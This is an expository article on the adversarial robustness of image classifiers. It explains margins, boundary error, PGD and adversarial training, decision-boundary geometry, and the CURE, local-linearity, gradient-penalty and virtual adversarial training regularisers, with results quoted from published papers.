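# Robustness of classifiers near decision boundaries and regularisers that penalise output change

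## Decision boundaries, margins and the errors counted near them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. People usually judge them by accuracy, the share of new images they label correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure how stable those labels are. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took up an earlier discovery by Szegedy's group that even accurate networks mislabel some images after changes too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples.

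A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and a small change can move an image near the edge of its region into another. Some training methods are meant to move these edges away from the data. They add an output-change penalty to the usual training loss, and this penalty grows with the difference between the network's outputs on an image and on a slightly altered copy. Judging whether such penalties work requires exact definitions of the edge, the distance to it, and the errors that occur near it.

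### Scores, probabilities and the boundary

For each input x the network computes one number per class, the class scores (also known as logits), written z₁, z₂ and so on. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the order of the classes, so it never changes the predicted class.

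The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. The margin of a labelled input is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

A margin is measured in score, not distance. Multiplying every score in the example by ten makes the margin ten times larger and raises the top probability from 0.67 to more than 0.9999. The classifier still gives every image the same label and the boundary does not move, so high confidence is not evidence of stability. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that brings it to the boundary, and it depends on how one measures a change.

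Most papers measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An adversary may make any change whose norm is at most the perturbation radius ε, provided that the pixels stay within their valid range. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, which gives 3,072 numbers, each counted as a "pixel" here. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual setting is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value. Radii in different norms are not comparable; for example, a change of 8/255 to every pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

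### Natural, robust and boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation, including none, gives a wrong label, and robust accuracy is one minus that. The third quantity comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, a training method with a trainable bound on the boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an allowed perturbation can make it get them wrong. The three are tied together by an identity:

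robust error = natural error + boundary error

If a classifier mislabels an input under some allowed perturbation, it either mislabels the unaltered input too, which counts towards natural error, or labels it correctly, which counts towards boundary error. No input can count towards both, so the two errors add up to the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels under some allowed perturbation.

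Suppose a classifier labels 100 images. It gets 15 wrong. It gets 28 right, but an adversary can flip their labels within the radius, and the remaining 57 keep the right label under every allowed change. Natural error is 15%, boundary error 28% and robust error 43%. These figures are rounded from the results for one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES, which had a natural accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61% under a standard 20-step attack.

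The 28% is a share of all 100 images. To judge how far to trust a correct answer, the relevant figure is the share of correct answers that an adversary can flip, which is 28 out of 85, or about 33%. The gap between the two figures widens as natural accuracy falls. A small boundary error alone also does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no decision boundary and so no boundary error, but with ten equally common classes it is wrong nine times in ten.

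### How a correct answer can be fragile

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a flat boundary in a space of many dimensions is enough to cause such fragility.

Take a linear classifier with two classes, which computes a single score f(x) = w·x + b and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. (Here f plays the part of the difference between two class scores, so for a positive image it is the margin.) Let the input be a CIFAR-10 image, let each of the 3,072 weights be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let a positive image have a score of +0.8. An adversary now lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. One pixel moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.0003. But all 3,072 contributions point the same way, and together they take off 0.96. The score drops to −0.16 and the label flips. (If some pixels are already close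 to the ends of their range the adversary gets a little less, hence "up to" 0.96.)

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If the sign of each pixel's change is random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score's shift has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Changing the image's label would take a shift 46 times as large, so no feasible amount of testing with random noise would reveal that a change of this size can alter the label.

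Goodfellow and colleagues noted that in a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by up to ε can shift the score by as much as εmn, which grows in proportion to n. A random change of the same size typically causes a shift that grows only with the square root of n. They also tested a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. Worst-case changes at ε = 0.25, a large radius, raised the error to 99%.

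It is less clear how far this account applies to deep networks, because it assumes that the network is close to linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks made of many linear pieces and found that the line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of those pieces, which directly contradicts it. The example with 3,072 pixels therefore shows that a classifier can be fragile without being irregular, but not that deep networks are fragile for the same reason. Still, thousands of tiny shifts that agree in sign can add up without exact linearity.

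### Boundary distance and the Lipschitz guarantee

For a linear classifier the boundary distance has an exact formula. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖* × ‖δ‖

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. If ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm, the dual norm is also ℓ2. If ‖δ‖ is the ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. To reach the boundary the perturbation must cancel the whole score, so its norm must be at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖*. Some perturbation always attains equality in Hölder's inequality (in the ℓ∞ case, equal steps against the sign of every weight), and so

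boundary distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

In the example, the ℓ1 norm of the weights is 30.72, so the distance to the decision boundary is 0.8 / 30.72 ≈ 0.026, or 6.6/255. This is slightly less than the radius of 8/255, so the adversary can change the predicted class.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the formula to many classes. The distance to the boundary with each other class is the score gap divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two weight vectors, and the smallest of these is the distance to the decision boundary. The nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest score. A class whose score is 1.0 lower, with a weight difference of norm 20, is 0.05 away, while one whose score is 1.5 lower, with a norm of 60, is only 0.025 away. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the weights with the gradients of the scores, steps to the boundary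 of this linear approximation, and repeats with new gradients until the label changes. The method is greedy, so it finds a small perturbation that changes the label, but not necessarily the smallest.

A guarantee needs a limit on how fast the scores can change anywhere. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, a correctly labelled input with margin M keeps its label under every perturbation smaller than M / L, because no shorter change can use up the margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, worked with the constant of the whole vector of scores in the ℓ2 norm, for which the guarantee is M / (√2 L). The √2 is there because one score can fall while another rises, and the gap between two coordinates of a vector can change by up to √2 times the length of the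 vector's change.

For the two-class linear classifier the guarantee is exact, because the Lipschitz constant of f is ‖w‖*. For deep networks, L is hard to find. Multiplying the bounds for the separate layers gives a bound on L, but the product is tight only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can, which rarely happens. For a network trained without any constraint, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the largest slope that they could find. With the other sources of slack, the guaranteed radius was roughly 80 times smaller than the perturbations that DeepFool found. Training the network to keep L small closes much of this gap. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, still describe numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks as vacuous, and note that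 architectures which enforce a small constant lose accuracy on unaltered inputs.

*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) uses the Lipschitz constant L to convert a radius in input space into a radius in score. An adversary with radius ε can change the margin by at most Lε, so only correctly classified inputs with a margin of Lε or less can contribute to boundary error. Counting those inputs gives an upper limit on boundary error, but the limit is useful only when L is tight.

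### Measuring a change in the output

An output-change penalty needs a measure of how far the output has moved. Many of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q over the classes is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. With p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), KL(p ‖ q) is about 0.23 and KL(q ‖ p) about 0.31 (in natural logarithms), so a penalty has to specify which output comes first. If p puts all its weight on the correct label, the divergence reduces to the negative log of the probability q gives that label, which is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise.

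KL divergence and boundary error measure different things. In the example just given, the output changes a good deal, but the first class remains the most probable. If the output instead goes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the label flips, but the divergence is only about 0.0008. A penalty on KL divergence can therefore be large for inputs whose labels are not at risk of flipping and very small for some whose labels are. The penalty serves as a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that training minimises in place of the number of errors, which changes only in whole steps and so provides no usable gradient.

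### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Both the training methods and the tests need a way to find harmful perturbations. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common choice. In the ℓ∞ norm it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
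2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the correct label less likely.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back into the allowed set: clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and any that has left the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

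On the linear classifier, one step of size ε from the original image finds the worst perturbation. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. On a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so PGD takes many small steps. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Its objective is

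minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the true label and L, in this formula, for the loss. For each batch of images the trainer runs PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies using the gradient at the inner maximum, though only under smoothness conditions that common networks violate. Mądry and colleagues relied on it anyway and found that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily. For logistic regression one can write the inner maximum down exactly: training sees each margin reduced by ε‖w‖₁.

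Training on random noise protects a classifier far less than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally. The same kind of network misclassified only 17.9% after training on FGSM examples.

Adversarial training compares the network's output on a perturbed image with the true label, whereas an output-change penalty compares it with the network's output on the unaltered image. The penalty therefore needs no label, but a network can reduce it to zero by returning the same output for every image, so it has to be combined with an ordinary loss that rewards correct answers.

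### Why attacks give only a lower bound

An attack that flips the label of a correctly classified image proves that the image belongs in the boundary error, but a failed attack does not prove that it doesn't, since a better search might have succeeded. Boundary error measured by attack is therefore a lower bound on the true boundary error, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Natural error can be measured without a search, so all of the uncertainty is in the boundary error.

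Zhang and colleagues' results show the size of the problem. They ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network (natural accuracy 84.92%, ε = 0.031). The right-hand column is natural accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Attack | Measured robust accuracy | Implied boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | 28.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | 28.3% |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 61.38% | 23.5% |
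| Carlini–Wagner | 81.24% | 3.7% |
| L-BFGS | 81.58% | 3.3% |

Running only the L-BFGS attack, an early method based on a general-purpose optimiser, would have given a boundary error of about 3% for a network where it is at least 28%. The close agreement between 20 and 1,000 steps of PGD is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because extra steps do not help when the gradient itself is misleading. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrate this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network's top probability is very close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. They took a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every entry of the gradient had vanished in this way and divided its scores by a constant. This made PGD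 far more effective without changing any predicted label or boundary distance. Such vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, a distortion of the loss surface that makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist.

Running several attacks helps if their results are combined image by image. If two attacks each flip 20 out of 100 images, with no image in common, the boundary error is at least 40%, though each attack alone shows only 20%. Goodfellow (2018) recommended this method in *New CleverHans Feature* and pointed out that the combined figure is still a lower bound. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, has since become a common test.

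An upper bound on boundary error requires proof that no allowed perturbation changes a given image's predicted class, and such proofs take a lot of computation. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used an exact optimisation method to search for either a proof or an adversarial example for each test image. For two of its networks it found one or the other for every image, so their robust error was known exactly. Where some images remain unsettled, part of the gap between the robust accuracy measured under attack and the proven minimum may be due to a weak attack. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that correcting known weaknesses of PGD lowered the measured robust accuracy of provably trained networks by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, in one case to within 0.46 points of the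 proven minimum.

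## How near the boundary lies to correctly classified images, and penalties on curvature

Boundary error depends on one chosen radius, so it doesn't show how far each image is from the decision boundary, or whether an adversary can reach that boundary in one direction or many. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured both for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks under study all labelled correctly.

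### Searching for the boundary in fifty directions

The main comparison is between two ResNet-50 image networks. One had ordinary training and labels 95.25% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The other had adversarial training with a perturbation radius of 0.5 and labels 90.83% correctly. All distances here are ℓ2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

For each image the search went as follows:

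1. Find the shortest perturbation that makes the network mislabel the image while every pixel stays in its valid range.
2. Find the shortest perturbation that does the same and is at right angles to the first.
3. Carry on, with each new perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are fifty.

The fifty perturbations span a 50-dimensional slice of the input space centred on the image. To study the directions between them, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions in the slice spanned by the first n perturbations and used a binary search along each one to find where the label changes.

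They report the accuracy that remains after a perturbation of a given length along each of the first ten directions. Dividing by the network's accuracy on unaltered images turns these figures into counts out of the 100 images:

| Length of perturbation (ℓ2) | Ordinary training: labels flipped, nearest direction | Ordinary training: tenth direction | Adversarial training: nearest direction | Adversarial training: tenth direction |
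|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. That length is enough to flip the ordinary network's label for nearly half the images. At length 0.25, a perturbation along the nearest direction flips the label of almost all of them, and one along the tenth direction still flips 89. The distance to the boundary keeps growing up to the fiftieth direction, but most of the growth comes in the first few.

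Adversarial training moves the boundary several times further away, but a perturbation of length 1 still flips 60 of the 100 labels. (Paiton and colleagues write in their abstract that boundary distances shrink after adversarial training, but they measured the opposite.) The perturbations for the adversarially trained network become visible from about the twentieth direction, whereas those for the ordinary network are still hard to see at the fiftieth.

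Szegedy's group hypothesised early on that adversarial examples are isolated points. If so, the boundary should be much further away along the second or third orthogonal direction than along the first, and a random direction between two vulnerable ones should usually miss the adversarial examples. Neither was generally true. The average distance to the boundary and its spread both rose smoothly as the slice gained dimensions, although in a minority of slices the boundary was much further away between the measured directions than along them. An adversary therefore has a large, connected region to target.

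The region is large only within the 50-dimensional slice. The slice has 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions, so only about an eighth of the length of random noise lies inside it, and the noise still rarely reaches the boundary.

The number of directions also implies that the boundary is curved, unless the search strayed far from the exact shortest perturbations. Only one direction leads straight to a flat boundary, and every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes, an image could have at most nine flat boundaries around it, one for each wrong class, so an exact search would find at most nine directions. This search found fifty for every image.

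These results come from only a hundred images and one training run of each kind on CIFAR-10. The search is greedy and approximate, so every distance is an upper bound. The sampled distances, however, may be too low, because Paiton and colleagues dropped any direction in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. They kept as few as 40% of directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably far away in the dropped directions, so leaving them out would make the region look more uniform than it is. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the search found fewer than thirty directions for more than 95% of images. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave the same pattern as ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with the boundary somewhat further away after adversarial training.

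### How sharply the boundary bends

A surface in n-dimensional space has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point. Each is one over the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in a particular direction. They are all zero for a flat surface and all 1/r for a sphere of radius r. Computing them requires second derivatives. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, the scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth replacement called ELU, and measured the curvature for 50 of the images in ten directions each.

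The adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary, both close to the images and halfway between pairs of test images. In both networks the boundary curved more within the slices found by the search than within random slices, and the two networks also differed more in the slices found by the search. At every boundary point, the surface curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Curvature depended much less on architecture and accuracy than on the kind of training.

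Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, and they tested these formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. One formula, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, was off by several orders of magnitude on the larger spheres. The errors of a second formula, by Poole's group, are smaller than they look, because in every case they equal what one extra curvature of zero would produce among otherwise correct values. Earlier conclusions that rest on that formula therefore probably still hold.

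### Why ordinary training may leave the boundary close

Ordinary training has less and less effect on the boundary once the network gives correct answers with confidence. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, worked out how slowly the boundary then moves for a network with two ReLU units, trained on two points with opposite labels at −1 and +1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point.

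Gradient descent approaches this position, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. The position of the boundary is a fraction. Its numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and its denominator grows only like ln(t), because the updates shrink exponentially as the network becomes more confident. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

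Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly improbable that larger networks do better, but they have no proof. Two points on a line also have no counterpart to the thousands of small pixel changes that add up in an image. For image classifiers, the result is at most a reason to doubt that longer ordinary training alone would move the boundary away from the images.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured the size of the boundary in realistic networks, rather than its distance from the data. They sampled random points and used a one-step attack to estimate the share that lie within a very small distance of the boundary, which is roughly proportional to the boundary's total surface area. Among convolutional networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, the more accurate ones had smaller boundaries.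 The pattern was less stable in fully connected networks, which are less suited to images. These results don't explain the distances in the table, because a small boundary can still pass close to the data.

### CURE: a penalty on the curvature of the loss

If adversarial training flattens the boundary, perhaps a penalty could flatten it directly, without the computation that attacks require. The penalties researchers have tried act on the loss, which is easier to differentiate than the boundary. If ℓ(x) is the loss on an image x with its true label, the Hessian of ℓ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss bends in different directions.

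Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial examples from DeepFool. The large eigenvalues shrank strongly, and a single FGSM step became nearly as effective an attack as 20 PGD steps. With ε = 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under the FGSM attack and 0.2% under the PGD attack. After the extra training, accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9% respectively.

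A quadratic approximation shows how curvature affects boundary distance. Take two classes, and let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the label flips. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, assumed positive. A perturbation of ℓ2 length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². Setting this equal to c and solving for α gives a lower bound:

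boundary distance ≥ (‖g‖ / ν) × (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the lower bound is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.2 when ν = 40. As ν goes to zero, it becomes c / ‖g‖, the formula for a linear function. An upper bound has the same form but replaces ‖g‖ with the component of the gradient along the most curved direction. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly along that direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The bounds hold only where the quadratic approximation does, so they explain the role of curvature but guarantee nothing about a real network.

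Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed fragility to networks being too linear, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their finding as contradicting this. The formula is consistent with both explanations, because a large gradient brings the boundary close even when the loss is perfectly linear, and curvature brings it closer still.

Their penalty, CURE (for curvature regularisation), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z, where H is the Hessian, but estimating it would take many directions for every image. CURE uses only one, the sign of the gradient scaled to length one, because the loss tends to bend most along the gradient. It also replaces the second derivative with a difference between two gradients a distance h apart:

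penalty = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The finite distance matters because an exact second derivative would miss the bends where a ReLU network's linear pieces meet. CURE adds two backward passes through the network, compared with about ten for a strong attack during adversarial training.

After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 36.3% at ε = 8/255 under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For the larger WideResNet-28-10, CURE gave 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. They ran 100 steps of PGD, which lowered the WideResNet's accuracy with CURE only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and they ran an attack that uses no gradients, which was weaker than PGD.

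Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) later tested a published CURE network more harshly in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They attacked each image towards every wrong class in turn and counted it as robust only if every attack failed. The network's robust accuracy was 37.6%. When they retrained CURE on a WideResNet-28-8, with smooth activations and a better learning-rate schedule, it reached 45.4%, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training in the same setting. Controlling curvature thus gives most of the robustness of adversarial training.

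### Local linearity regularisation

CURE compares the gradient at two points. Qin and colleagues instead penalise the largest error that a linear prediction of the loss makes anywhere in the allowed set:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

This quantity leads to a bound on the damage that an adversary can do. Adding and subtracting the linear prediction gives

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)]

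The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is at most γ(ε, x). So for every allowed δ

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

In the ℓ∞ norm the first term on the right is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. If that bound is 0.3, γ is 0.2 and the image's loss is 0.1, no allowed perturbation raises the loss above 0.6. A cross-entropy loss below log 2, about 0.69, means that the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the image is still classified correctly. In practice γ comes from a search that may miss the worst point, so the calculation is an estimate rather than a proof.

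The same quantity limits how far a one-step attack can fall short of the worst case. If no pixel is near the ends of its range, one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient reaches a loss of at least ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ − γ, and no allowed perturbation reaches more than ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ. The shortfall is therefore at most 2γ. If γ is 0.1, a single step is nearly as good as an exhaustive search, but if γ is 10, it may find no adversarial example.

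Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD and measured γ at ε = 8/255. It was on the order of 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Under a strong attack, the first two networks had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, and the other three had between 45.9% and 46.1%. Training with one or two steps had made the loss surface too jagged for such short attacks to search effectively, which is a case of gradient masking.

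Local linearity regularisation (LLR) adds two separately weighted terms, γ(ε, x) and |δ·∇ℓ(x)|, to the ordinary loss. Here δ is the perturbation for which the linear prediction is least accurate. Finding δ also takes PGD steps, but only a few. With two steps and only the γ term, a network reached 44.5% robust accuracy in a setting where two-step adversarial training gave none.

It may seem odd that γ alone is enough, because a linear loss can still be steep. The reason is that cross-entropy is never negative. A step of size ε against the gradient has a predicted loss of ℓ(x) − ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. If that is below zero, the prediction must be wrong by at least the shortfall, and therefore

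ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ(ε, x)

A network with a small loss and a small γ must also have a small gradient. (Qin and colleagues derive a related bound from a quadratic approximation.) This may also explain why CURE works without directly penalising the size of the gradient. Even so, including the gradient term gave better results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, LLR needed two search steps, while the adversarial training that Qin and colleagues used for comparison needed thirty. On the same 128 processors, LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36.

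On CIFAR-10 they trained four methods on the same network, a WideResNet-40-8 with smooth activations, and tested them at ε = 8/255. The "single" attack aims at whichever wrong class is currently strongest, and the "all-class" attack tries every wrong class:

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, single attack | Robust accuracy, all-class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
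| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the single attack but third under the all-class attack. LLR lost only about two points between the two attacks, which fits the claim that robustness is easier to measure accurately when the loss is more linear, but TRADES lost even less. LLR's lead was also less secure than it appears in the table, because a published TRADES network with a different architecture reached 52.58% under the same attack, within a quarter of a point of LLR's score.

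On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, LLR had a robust accuracy of 47.0%, against 39.7% for adversarial training, and a higher natural accuracy as well. These figures come from the first 1,000 test images and a single attack, because trying all thousand classes would have taken days. The true robust accuracies are probably lower, since the all-class attack lowered every method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, LLR's robust accuracy was 6.1%, no better than that of the other methods, and its natural accuracy was 51.2%, against 64.1% for adversarial training.

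The ImageNet result was a record in 2019 but no longer is. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports 56.12% for adversarial training at the same radius under AutoAttack. Its network is a Swin transformer, a newer type, so the difference is not due to the training method alone.

### Penalising the gradient alone

Leaving γ out of the bound gives a simpler penalty on the size of the gradient at the unaltered image, which needs no search for perturbations. Training must still differentiate a gradient, which usually means a second backward pass through the first. Finlay (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided this by estimating the gradient term from finite differences, and trained ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Finlay reported results competitive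 with adversarial training, but most researchers still considered gradient penalties much weaker.

There is a good reason to expect weakness. The penalty controls the slope at one point, and a network could satisfy it with a flat spot at the image and a steep slope just beyond. Even so, adversarially trained networks do have small gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found an average ℓ1 norm of about 3,900 for an ordinary Swin transformer on ImageNet and 37 for an adversarially trained one. They then trained the same architecture on unaltered images only, with a penalty on this norm, and tested it with AutoAttack:

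| Training method | Natural accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training. The gap between the two methods widens from 0.4 points at the smallest radius to 4.5 at the largest, as would be expected if the neglected γ matters more further from the image. However, the comparison at small radii slightly favours the penalty, because the adversarial training targeted a radius of 4/255 throughout. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered natural accuracy by about 1.5 points.

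Robustness depends on where the gradient is concentrated as well as on its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network so that the gradients of its class scores concentrated on the edges of objects in the image, as they do in robust networks, without constraining the size of the gradients. This alone gave a robust accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255.

They attribute the poor results of earlier gradient penalties to the ReLU. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps where two linear pieces meet, so gradient descent cannot reliably minimise the penalty. To test this, they trained two copies of a ResNet-50 with the same penalty, one with ReLUs and one with a smooth function called GeLU instead. The ReLU copy collapsed to a natural accuracy of 16.94% and a robust accuracy of 6.82%, while the smooth copy reached 60.34% and 30.00%. Under adversarial training, the same replacement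 raised robust accuracy only from 31.60% to 32.64%. Even smooth networks collapsed under a penalty of useful strength unless they were trained with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate, so the ReLU may not account for all of the earlier failures.

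## Virtual adversarial training: penalising output change without labels

Penalties on the gradient or curvature of the loss need the true label of every training image, because the loss is computed from the label. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) instead penalises changes in the network's output, so it can also learn from unlabelled images, which are usually much cheaper to collect. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) applied it to convolutional networks and compared it more fully with random noise.

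### The penalty

Let p(x) be the class probabilities that the network gives for an image x, and let r be a perturbation. The change in the output is

D(r) = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

VAT's penalty is the largest value of D(r) over all perturbations r with ℓ2 norm at most ε. "Virtual" refers to the network's current output, which stands in for the missing label. The 2015 paper puts a minus sign in front of the penalty and calls the result local distributional smoothness (LDS). The 2017 paper drops the minus sign but keeps the name, so a high LDS means a smooth output in the 2015 paper and an abruptly changing one in the 2017 paper.

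Training minimises

average cross-entropy over the labelled images + α × average penalty over all images

For small ε the penalty grows in proportion to ε², so raising α has much the same effect as raising ε. Miyato and colleagues left α at 1 in their main experiments and tuned only ε.

### Why the worst direction is an eigenvector

A single gradient step from the image, as in FGSM, is impossible here because the gradient of D with respect to r is zero at r = 0. D is never negative and equals zero at r = 0, so that point is a minimum.

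The first useful information is in the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

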